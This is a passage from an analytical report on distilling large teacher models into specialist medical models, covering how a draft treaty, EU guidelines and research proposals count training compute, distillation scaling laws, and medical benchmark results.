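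The draft lists medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations as examples of activities that might get an exception. An exception could permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The head of the technical body would have to judge other activities safe, and the United States and China could each veto an exception. Chemistry and materials science are not named, but they could qualify under the general wording.

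An exception of this kind would suit a large medical base model better than a new teacher model. A frontier model is useful as a teacher because of its broad ability to reason and explain, and the treaty exists to stop new models from gaining more of that ability. A developer who asked to train a general model at 10^25 FLOP because doctors needed better traces would probably be refused.

### Restrictions on distillation research

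The draft's research rules could also apply to developers whose training runs are too small to report. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science, as long as the research doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Collecting better sodium cases is clearly allowed.

Research on distillation itself is less clearly permitted. The restricted category includes improvements in training general-purpose systems that would greatly increase their capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop them. Better distillation could do both. For example, storing a teacher model's scores in advance saves compute, and a medical team might want to use this method too.

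The restricted category also includes training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A critic could argue that this describes distillation, which is often used to give a student model a large model's abilities with much less training compute. A medical developer would answer that the aim is to diagnose kidney disease cheaply. The treaty's research division would have to decide between them.

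The division could class restricted work as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or as prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. Such a ban could easily affect specialists more than the FLOP limits do, because medical developers mostly borrow their methods from people working on general models. If that research stopped, medical developers would still have today's methods, but improvements would come only from the application research that the treaty allows.

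### How the EU guidelines count

European law has the best-developed rule that explicitly covers distillation. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold triggers duties rather than a ban. The July 2025 guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them.

For the 10^25 threshold, developers add up the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including the forward passes that produced synthetic training data if the data aren't public. Discarded samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the compute for all 100. The doctors would have to include all 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP that their teacher model used to generate text.

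The compute used to *train* a parent model for distillation doesn't count, even when the parent and the student are versions of the same model. The Commission also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as those that assign rewards in reinforcement learning. If a live teacher scores a student's text, the teacher's training is exempt, but the scoring probably counts under the general rule because it contributes directly to the student's capabilities.

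The rules treat weights very differently from text. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights, or merges several models by averaging their weights, all the compute that trained those weights counts. The total for the doctors' specialist therefore includes the base model's 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold, but none of the teacher's 4 × 10^24. Similarly, if a developer trains seven medical experts and combines them, the compute behind every expert counts when the developer averages their weights, but not when it distills them into one student.

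Publishing the synthetic data removes the compute that generated it from the count. The European Commission reasons that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Publishing their traces would lower the doctors' count by a trivial amount, but a developer who pretrains on trillions of tokens of teacher-written text could lower its count by more than 10^24 FLOP.

The rules are also unclear about failed work. Rejected samples count if the developer trains on others from the same batch, but a failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer throws the results away. If the doctors reject 90 per cent of one teacher's traces and then switch to another teacher, they could plausibly describe the first batch as rejected samples or as a failed experiment.

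The EU uses a different count for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose. Developers include only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which excludes the compute used to generate the teacher's output. A distilled model can therefore have a larger total for deciding whether it poses what the law calls systemic risk than for deciding whether it is general-purpose.

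### The case for counting the teacher

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting much more compute than the EU does. It starts from the principle that a developer should count all the compute it uses to make a model, including what it uses to train a teacher model for distillation. Otherwise, the developer could shift most of the work into exempt activities and report only the small amount left.

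Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its developers reported direct costs of less than 6 million dollars, but that total left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which they had distilled to improve the model. The paper was about reporting standards rather than a ban, but developers would have a much stronger incentive to leave things out if a model's legality depended on the total.

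Their main exemption is for free, open resources made by someone else. They argue that it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into a downloaded model or dataset, and that using one adds no capability beyond what is already available to anyone. To stop developers from releasing half-finished models just to keep them out of the count, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer.

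Under these principles, the doctors' compute total depends on where they get their teacher model. If they download DeepSeek-R1, they can ignore its training and count only the compute they use to run it. If they pay for answers from a closed model, they have to count the compute used to answer their queries, and may need to estimate it from the price. If Google trains a teacher and then distils a medical model from it, Google has to count the teacher's training. The doctors would not have to count the training of the base model they downloaded, although EU law counts it in full.

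Casper and colleagues also want separate limits on cost and compute, because developers can trade one for the other. Generating training text with a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute, which developers can avoid by paying more for people to write the text. A specialist model trained on explanations by kidney doctors would therefore have a low FLOP count but a high cost.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, published narrower guidance in 2024. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the Forum would count only end-to-end training, let the calculation vary with the context, and leave out discarded branches of development. They think this would let developers hide substantial parts of a project. But the narrower guidance is easier to apply, and the broader approach has trouble with a general teacher. If one teacher serves twenty specialists and millions of ordinary users,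 adding all of its training compute to each specialist's total counts the same compute twenty times. Any way of dividing it would be fairly arbitrary.

### Unreleased teachers

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a more deliberate way around the rules. A developer trains an "Incognito" teacher above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and instead sells a student distilled from it that falls below the threshold. The public gets much of the larger model's capability, while the developer avoids the duties that come with releasing the teacher. They note that this depends on whether regulators check unreleased models.

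Before the EU guidelines appeared, researchers found that the AI Act didn't address how to count a distilled model's compute. The guidelines have since answered part of that question in the developer's favour by leaving the teacher's training out of the student's total. The draft treaty restricts training whether or not a developer releases the result, so it would stop developers from training new teachers to get around the cap. A company could still use a secret teacher that it trained before the agreement.

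One of the two remedies Pistillo and Villalobos propose is to regulate a student model whenever its teacher was above the compute threshold, whatever the student's own compute. In Europe, this would mean more paperwork and testing. Under a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would outlaw every new student of DeepSeek-R1, including the specialist kidney model.

The other remedy is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. The estimated saving is up to a factor of ten, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would become 10^23. An 8-billion-parameter student could then train on only about 2 trillion tokens in total, so developers could not use most current base models of that size.

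The factor of ten is the weak part of this proposal because it is based partly on students that are about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot results from one set of experiments in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Using that factor would put the adjusted limit at 4 × 10^23 FLOP and allow about 8 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure such savings.

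Their proposals also conflict when a developer fine-tunes a model on a teacher's traces. For ordinary fine-tuning, they would count the extra compute only above 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose this figure because an increase of 14.4 per cent is about the smallest that reliably improves a model's general performance. The doctors' run used less than 0.002 per cent of the base model's training compute, so it would be exempt as fine-tuning. But it is also distillation, so the first remedy would regulate the resulting model if the teacher was above the threshold.

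### The specialist under each rule

The table shows how the three main approaches apply to the doctors' model if the doctors download the base model and DeepSeek-R1 from other developers, run DeepSeek-R1 themselves, and keep the traces private.

| Computation | FLOP | Draft treaty | EU, towards 10^25 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 1.7 × 10^24 | Separate run, over the limit if new | Counts | Exempt |
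| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^24 | Separate run, over the limit if new | Exempt | Exempt |
| Writing 400,000 traces | 5.9 × 10^19 | Doesn't count on a plain reading | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning the student | 2.9 × 10^19 | Counts | Counts | Counts |

If it is built with existing models, the specialist is comfortably legal under the draft treaty and well below the EU threshold. If the doctors instead worked for a company that had trained the teacher for this project, the principles of Casper and colleagues would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would still be below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the project would be illegal under a ban at 10^24.

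A government that wants both a cap and distilled specialists therefore has to leave existing teachers' training compute out of the student's count and accept that some students will be more capable than it would expect from their own FLOP. It could test the students directly, but the draft treaty provides for tests only on models from declared runs, and developers would never have to declare a fine-tuning run as small as the doctors'.

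## What scaling laws say about how much a student can learn

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, ICML 2025) estimates how much a student gains from its teacher. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The paper's law also includes the teacher's quality as an input.

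### The experiments and the formula

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, using up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers varied the student's size and training text with a fixed teacher in some runs, and varied the teacher with a fixed student in others. They fitted their scaling law to 697 distillation runs and 73 runs of ordinary training.

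They measured each model by its average loss per token on real text, where lower is better. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8 per cent. For ordinary training, the fitted formula is

L₀ = 1.220 + (3355 / N^0.408 + 18186 / D^0.431)^0.452

N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding table, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.220 is the part of the loss that no amount of size or data removes. For a student with a teacher, the formula becomes

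Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−2.549) × M × (2243 / N^0.321 + 24181 / D^0.637)^0.764

M = (1 + (Lₜ / (1.315 × L₀))^11.1)^(−47.0)

Lₛ is the student's loss, Lₜ is the teacher's, and L₀ is the loss the same student would reach if trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Everything after the first Lₜ measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer. Lₜ^(−2.549) rises as the teacher improves, since a better teacher is harder to imitate. M lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the teacher is far ahead of the student, but drops quickly as the student catches up.

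The formula's predictions were within about 1 per cent of the measured losses, even when it was fitted only to weaker students and then used to predict stronger ones. The teacher's size and training text affect the prediction only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time should be as useful as a large one with the same loss.

### Replacing a strong teacher with a weaker one

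One student in the study had 546 million parameters and trained on about 11 billion tokens. The formulas give these losses for it with two of the study's teachers, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

| Training | Compute used to train the teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | None | None | 2.51 |
| Teacher with 1.82 billion parameters | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.25 | 2.42 |
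| Teacher with 7.75 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.00 | 2.38 |

The weaker teacher took one-eighteenth as much compute to train, yet it gives the student about two-thirds of the improvement that the stronger one would. The two students' losses differ by only about 2 per cent, so a small student doesn't lose much when a good teacher replaces a very good one. That difference is twice the formula's usual error, so the two-thirds is a rough estimate.

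### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Past a certain point, a better teacher makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues saw this effect, called the *capacity gap*, in their smaller students. For the student above, the formula predicts that the best teacher would have a loss of about 1.8. A teacher with a loss of 1.5 would leave the student at 2.43, no better than the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher does. Both predictions are extrapolations, because the formula gives even the study's largest model a loss of about 1.93 at 20 tokens per parameter.

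The experiments are evidence against an earlier explanation that the teacher is too big. Researchers had proposed that the ideal teacher grows in proportion to the student, but teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students. In a separate test with small networks on an artificial puzzle, the teacher's size stayed fixed while only its training data grew, and the student still improved at first and then got worse.

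Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a very good teacher uses part of its ability on things the student can't represent. They prove this for a simple mathematical model. Suppose, for example, that the truth has four components, each of strength 1, and the teacher's squared strengths can add up to at most 2. A teacher that learns only two components can give each its full strength of 1. A teacher that learns all four is closer to the truth but has to reduce each to 0.71. A student with room for two components copies them at 1 from the first teacher and at 0.71 from the second, so it ends up further from the truth when it learns from the more accurate teacher.

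In the language models, the mismatch between student and teacher grew as the teacher improved, and the student had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident. Both findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, since nobody has shown that a real language model trades off components in this way. Raising the temperature had also been proposed, to make the teacher's probabilities easier to learn, but it didn't help, and the best temperature was 1. The researchers suspect that earlier studies found otherwise because they reused their training data many times.

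### When distillation saves compute

According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation takes less compute than ordinary training only if the student's training stays below a certain amount of text or compute, which is higher for larger students. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses, such as teaching more students or serving customers. If someone has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better use of the compute.

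Distillation saves the 546-million-parameter student little or no compute once the teacher's computation is counted. Trained on ordinary text, the student would need about 26 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.42, compared with 11 billion under distillation, and its training would take 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^19. But the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher also has to process the text to supply its probabilities, which takes another 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. If the teacher already exists, distillation therefore saves about 10 per cent. With the larger teacher, distillation takes about 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP in total, while ordinary training would reach the same loss of 2.38 with 1.5 × 10^20.

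If a developer has to train the smaller teacher first, about ten students like this one would have to be trained on its stored probabilities for the project to break even on compute. A 1 per cent error in the predicted loss could put that number anywhere from 6 to 15. With the larger teacher, breaking even would take about 65 students.

Distillation also stops helping once the student has enough text to train on. It changes how a student learns but not what a network of that size can represent, so ordinary training eventually reaches the same performance if it runs long enough, though distillation from a badly chosen teacher never does. Larger students need better teachers to gain anything. In one set of experiments, every teacher improved a student of 198 million parameters, but only the teachers with the most training compute, 10^21 FLOP, improved a student of 1.82 billion.

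### If nobody may train larger teachers

The draft treaty would leave existing teachers in use, so developers with access to them would have no teacher to train.

Replacing frontier models with teachers trained within the cap looks surprisingly easy by this measure. The ordinary scaling formula predicts a loss of about 1.71 for the best model under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and 1.65 with the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP behind DeepSeek-R1. For an 8-billion-parameter student trained on a trillion tokens, the distillation formula gives the best teacher a loss of about 1.7, so a teacher trained at the cap would be close to ideal. Given the calculations above, though, training one would make sense only if many specialists shared it.

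New base models may not need a teacher. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, just under the cap, both formulas predict a loss of 1.83, even with the best possible teacher. In some cases an old teacher could even do harm. When Busbridge and colleagues used a 546-million-parameter model to teach one of 1.82 billion, the student did better than its teacher at first but moved back towards the teacher's level as it trained on more of the teacher's output. They suggest starting with distillation and then switching to ordinary text, but they left that for future work.

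This calculation extends the formulas far beyond the training runs they were fitted to, and it treats teachers as predictors of web text. DeepSeek-R1 is useful to doctors because of the reasoning it writes out, which loss on web text hardly measures. The calculation is a reason to doubt that small students always need ever larger teachers, but it doesn't show that a teacher trained under the compute cap could explain a difficult kidney case.

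### Fine-tuning with more and more examples

Specialist developers mostly fine-tune existing base models. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to this. They took a collection of 939,000 instructions with good responses and made smaller sets from it, starting at 10,000. On each set, they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter teacher and students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then distilled the teacher into the students, using a mixture of the given responses and responses the students wrote themselves. The table shows how many points distillation added to each student's average score on five tests of reasoning, science and following instructions.

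| Examples | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| 40,000 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 150,000 | +1.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 939,000 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of distillation shrinks as labelled data grows, because the student can learn from the examples most of what the teacher learned from them. The results support this for the two larger students. The benefit to the smallest student shows no clear decline, so a very small specialist model might keep benefiting from a teacher. Even the early gains are modest, at most 2.4 points on average, although the figure given in the paper's text is up to 5 per cent. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since the students were distilled after ordinary fine-tuning.

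Replacing the 70-billion-parameter teacher with one of the same size but much broader training in following instructions improved the 8-billion-parameter student by about 4 per cent, even when the student trained on all 939,000 examples. The new teacher helped because it had knowledge missing from the student's data, which a teacher can have without being larger.

Adding general-purpose examples did little to improve science scores. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 939,000 examples, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter student's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 29.9 to 30.0 per cent. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam across many subjects, fell from 38.4 to 34.7 per cent. Its average score improved because of gains on other tests, mainly of reasoning puzzles and following instructions.

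Liu and colleagues also tried a small specialist task, grade-school science questions with only 1,100 training examples. Here the teacher's most useful contribution was 100,000 invented questions with answers:

| Student | Fine-tuning only | With distillation | With invented questions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 26.7% | 38.1% | 70.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.3% | 68.7% | 80.5% |
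| 8 billion parameters | 78.0% | 77.1% | 85.7% |

The teacher scored 91.4 per cent. The smallest student began near chance, so some of its improvement may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the benefit came from a moderate number of invented questions, and adding more helped less and less. This is evidence that a teacher would help a hospital with a thousand confirmed cases a lot at the start, and that a saved archive of the teacher's questions might provide most of that help.

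### How many facts a small model can hold

Good reasoning doesn't help much if the model has never learned that a disease exists. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts language models can store, using artificial collections of facts such as the capital of a country. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter (20 bits are enough to pick one item out of a million). A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

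A model reaches that limit only if it sees each fact about 1,000 times during training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, but models trained for fewer than about 35 passes over the training data memorised almost nothing accurately. Those models had at most half a billion parameters, and larger ones probably need fewer repetitions.

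A small model has room for facts about rare diseases, but it sees them too few times in training to learn them well. Suppose a developer wants an 8-billion-parameter model to know 100 facts about each of 10,000 rare diseases, at 20 bits a fact. Those 20 million bits would fit in 10 million parameters, or about 0.1 per cent of the model. But the model will learn very little in pretraining about a disease that appears in only a handful of web pages. Fine-tuning on the kidney doctors' traces wouldn't fix this, because three passes show the student a fact only three times unless it recurs in many cases.

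The developer could repeat the facts deliberately. If each fact takes 20 tokens to state, showing the model all one million facts 1,000 times takes 20 billion tokens and 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a tenth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. The facts can come from a medical reference work, so the developer doesn't need a frontier model, though a teacher model could help by rewording them.

A catalogue of 100 million obscure compounds with ten facts each would take 20 billion bits at the same rate, more than an 8-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Showing a model each fact in the catalogue 1,000 times would take almost 10^24 FLOP, nearly ten times the draft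 treaty's limit for post-training. A specialist chemistry model would do better to look compounds up in a database and use its parameters for general rules about how they react.

### From loss to skill

The distillation law predicts loss, but there is little evidence connecting loss to the skills that matter most. Busbridge and colleagues found that scores on simple tests of language and common sense improved as loss fell, in much the same way for distilled and ordinary models. But most of their models scored close to chance on school mathematics and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so the study can't show how either skill depends on loss. They attribute the low scores to the web text used to train the models.

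Their law also covers only students trained to match a teacher's probabilities. They expect the broad findings to carry over to students trained on written output, as most specialist medical models are, but they haven't tested this, and they warn that loss and test scores may be related differently for those students. In one of their side experiments, students that learned the teacher's full probabilities had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of less than 1 percentage point, while students that learned only the teacher's single most likely token were overconfident, with a gap of 22 to 39 points. Training on sampled text should cause less overconfidence than training on only the top token, but a doctor would want to check how sure a student is when it is wrong.

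Average loss can also hide changes that matter to a doctor. Suppose one token in 200 names the diagnosis, and a student raises the probability it assigns to the correct diagnosis from 10 to 90 per cent. Its loss on that token falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.011. On an average loss of 2.4, that is less than half a per cent, which is smaller than the scaling law's prediction error.

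## Medical experiments that measure correct answers

Developers of distilled medical models mostly test them on the same few benchmarks, which are scored by correct answers rather than loss. MedQA contains questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Its test set has 1,273 questions, and the pass mark is 60 per cent. MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA contains questions about published research to be answered yes, no or maybe. MedXpertQA is much harder. Its questions are expert-level and have about ten options each, so guessing scores about 10 per cent.

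### Meerkat and HuatuoGPT-o1

Many early small medical models got extra pretraining on medical text. According to *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026), this added knowledge but did little to improve multi-step reasoning for the resources it used. Meerkat's developers instead had GPT-4 solve MedQA questions step by step and write further questions and solutions from medical textbooks, then fine-tuned small models on the results.

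*Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Meerkat scored 70.6 per cent on MedQA, well above the pass mark. A 70-billion-parameter version scored 82.6 per cent, 1.2 points above its teacher, GPT-4. That lead amounts to about 15 of the 1,273 questions and could easily be luck. Newer models have scored higher, but most later projects still use the same method.

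In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), the student first learned from about 20,000 traces by GPT-4o, then went through reinforcement learning with a medical verifier scoring its answers. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports MedQA scores for each stage with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model scored 58.7 per cent before either stage, 70.2 after training on the traces and 72.6 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitating the teacher. *OctoMed* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning alone was enough to produce a good reasoning model for medical questions with images.

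### Newer experiments

Huang and colleagues found that a student model needs few traces to improve. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces raised their 7-billion-parameter m1 model from 61.5 to 71.0 per cent on MedQA, and fine-tuning on the full set of 23,000 raised it to 75.8. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, without this fine-tuning, scored 74.6 or 76.4, depending on the prompt. On this exam, fine-tuning on the full set helped about as much as making the model ten times larger.

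MedReason tried to fix errors in the traces themselves. In one example, GPT-4o wrongly dismisses early steroids as a treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome. To prevent such mistakes, Wu and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. For each question, they searched the graph for the shortest paths between the terms in the question and those in the correct answer. GPT-4o then wrote a trace based on the most relevant paths. This cost about $3,600 in fees and left 32,682 traces after filtering.

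In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, each question with its correct answer and relevant passages from Wikipedia. They prompted it to write reasoning that led to the answer in English, Italian or Spanish.

*MedCoach* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reused m1's 1,000 questions, with a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. A second large model, the "coach", split each solution into smaller questions and corrected the answers with facts from a knowledge graph. The student trained on these smaller questions first. It then learned to prefer correct answers to deliberately corrupted ones, such as answers that name the wrong drug or turn a reason to avoid a drug into a reason to use it. After that, it trained on whole solutions.

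The evidence for MedThink, the method in which a teacher corrects the student's errors, is the weakest of the group. Su and colleagues report that it beat six alternatives on every test. But on 100 questions from CMExam, a Chinese medical exam, their student's score rose only from 22.4 to 27.3, while a rival strategy that mixed explanations with general data reached 49. Two other strategies scored 10 and 6, far worse than guessing, which suggests that those students had stopped answering in a format that could be scored. MedThink did better on patient consultations, where the student's score rose from 79 to 89.

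Su and colleagues also report 56.4 per cent accuracy in gastroenterology, but that figure includes the 755 questions the student trained on. On the 200 unseen questions, the student got 116 right, compared with 112 before training and 122 for a rival strategy. The teacher was the student's own base model, so the experiment isn't evidence about learning from a stronger model.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Training examples | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
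|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1, traces only | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | About 20,000 | MedQA | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, MedReason | GPT-4o with a knowledge graph | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,682 | MedQA | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, m1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | MedQA | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, m1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 23,493 | MedQA | 61.5 | 75.8 |
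| Huang and colleagues, m1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 32B | 1,000 | MedQA | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| Ferrazzi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B with Wikipedia | Llama 3.1 8B | 34,293 | MedQA, English | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| Ferrazzi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B with Wikipedia | Qwen3 8B | 34,293 | MedQA, English | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Li and colleagues, MedCoach | DeepSeek-R1 (newer version) | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | MedQA | 61.5 | 73.7 |
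| Su and colleagues, MedThink | Qwen2 72B | Qwen 7B | 13,887 | CMExam, 100 questions | 22.4 | 27.3 |
| Su and colleagues, MedThink | Student's own base model | Qwen2 7B | 755 | Gastroenterology, 200 questions | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The students still score well below their best teachers. Li and colleagues found that the newer DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.1 per cent on MedQA, almost 20 points more than their 7-billion-parameter student.

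### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of several changes. The untrained student usually answers immediately, while the trained one reasons first, and models often do better when asked to reason. When Huang and colleagues asked their untrained 7-billion-parameter model to reason first, its MedQA score rose from 61.5 to 64.5, which accounts for about a third of the improvement they got from training on 1,000 traces.

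The student also trains on new exam questions and answers written by people. To measure the effect of this human-written material, Ferrazzi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions and answers with and without the teacher's reasoning traces. On MedQA in English, the model scored 63.1 per cent before training, 59.6 after training on answers alone and 67.4 after training on answers with reasoning from Qwen3-32B that did not yet draw on Wikipedia. Training on answers alone seems to have made the student slightly worse, so the whole gain came from the teacher's text. Averaged over three exams in three languages, the traces added only 2.7 points over answers alone, and on MedMCQA in English they added nothing.

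Even this comparison doesn't show that the teacher had to be stronger than the student. A student trained on answers alone never practises writing out its steps, and it might learn to do so from its own successful attempts. AlphaMed, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces, is a more direct test of that possibility.

The base model can matter as much as the traces. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which is newer than m1's base model and has just over half as many parameters. Without medical fine-tuning, it scored 72.0 per cent on MedQA, the same score they measured for m1 after it was trained on 23,000 traces. MedCoach training then raised Qwen3-4B's score to 78.7. Qwen3's developers used distillation to make their small models, so some of that 72.0 probably also comes from a larger teacher.

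### Questions, filters, facts and longer reasoning

Several of the studies added or removed one ingredient at a time, and the table shows the average effect of each ingredient. The studies used different sets of tests, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Ingredient | Study | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 questions instead of 1,000 | Huang and colleagues | +3.1 to +3.8 |
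| Choosing hard questions | Huang and colleagues | +0.3 to +1.0 |
| Balancing specialties and sources | Huang and colleagues | +1.5 |
| Discarding traces that lead to a wrong answer | Wu and colleagues | +1.1 |
| Adding facts from Wikipedia | Ferrazzi and colleagues | +2.4 |
| Splitting solutions into small questions | Li and colleagues | +1.3 |
| Adding facts from a knowledge graph | Li and colleagues | +0.6 |
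| Training against corrupted answers | Li and colleagues | +0.6 |

Adding questions helped most, but gaining three or four points took 23 times as many. Balancing a set of 1,000 questions gave almost half that gain with almost no extra teacher output, which is useful if access to the teacher is limited or about to end.

The smaller effects are less certain. In the m1 paper, what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter model averages 57.8 per cent in the main results and 56.6 per cent in the comparison of ingredients. This unexplained 1.2-point gap is larger than the benefit of choosing hard questions.

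Filtering also helped only slightly. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question using only the finished trace, and discarded the trace if the answer was wrong. This removed 29 per cent of the traces and raised the average score by 1.1 points, although the MedXpertQA score fell from 17.8 to 16.4. GPT-4o had already seen the correct answer when it wrote each trace, with instructions to reason as if it hadn't. A trace written that way can easily reach the right answer through a false step, and the filter would keep it.

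Huang and colleagues found that letting their student models reason for longer before answering helped up to about 4,000 tokens, with little benefit beyond that. They also tried forcing the students to reconsider, which can improve answers in mathematics but in medicine sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one case, a student had to name the artery that stops kidneys fused at their lower ends from rising to their normal position. It correctly named the inferior mesenteric artery, but when made to think again, it stated a false fact and changed its answer.

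Missing knowledge seems to be the main limit. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the student trained on 1,000 traces reasoned at length and still failed, because it hadn't learned which larger artery supplies a small artery near the nose. The student trained on 23,000 traces got this fact right, and so did the 32-billion-parameter student trained on only 1,000. This example fits the Wikipedia result.

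Even when the facts come from reference works, a strong model seems to be better at working them into the traces. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, the student averaged 65.0 per cent on five exams with a large DeepSeek model as coach, 63.0 when it acted as its own coach, and 62.5 with ordinary training on the teacher's traces.

### The same students with different traces

Ferrazzi and colleagues also fine-tuned two students on four collections of traces. The table shows the average change in each student's score across three exams in three languages.

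| Traces | Teacher | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Qwen3 8B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | DeepSeek-R1 | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| Ferrazzi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B with Wikipedia | +4.9 | +2.9 |
| MedReason | GPT-4o with a knowledge graph | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | GPT-4o | −0.6 | +3.8 |

m1's traces were the best collection for Llama and the worst for Qwen3, and the collection that worked best for Qwen3 was the worst for Llama. The paper's text claims that its own traces won almost everywhere, but m1's traces did better on Llama in eight of the nine combinations of exam and language. All the collections except the paper's own are in English only, which puts them at a disadvantage here. On the English exams alone, m1's traces still come first for Llama and last for Qwen3.

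One plausible reason is that Qwen3 had already learned to reason at length before this training, while Llama had not. Another is that the training settings differed along with the traces. Ferrazzi and colleagues kept each project's own settings, and the m1 paper lists a learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, 20 times as high as MedReason's. A learning rate that teaches Llama new habits could damage better ones that Qwen3 already has. Either way, a hospital can't pick the best archive of traces from a published ranking and would have to test the archives on its own base model.

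Results for a single collection of traces also vary between laboratories. Wu and colleagues found that MedReason's traces raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MedQA by 9.7 points. Ferrazzi and colleagues used the same traces, student model and exam in English and found a gain of 0.5 points. Part of the difference arises because Ferrazzi and colleagues used a stronger baseline, in which they showed the untrained model two similar questions with answers before each test question.

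More traces can make a model worse if it has already learned from a teacher. BrainHealthAI, a developer of medical models, fine-tuned the finished 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 on a collection that included MedReason's traces. The model's MedQA score fell from 77.9 to 72.1 per cent.

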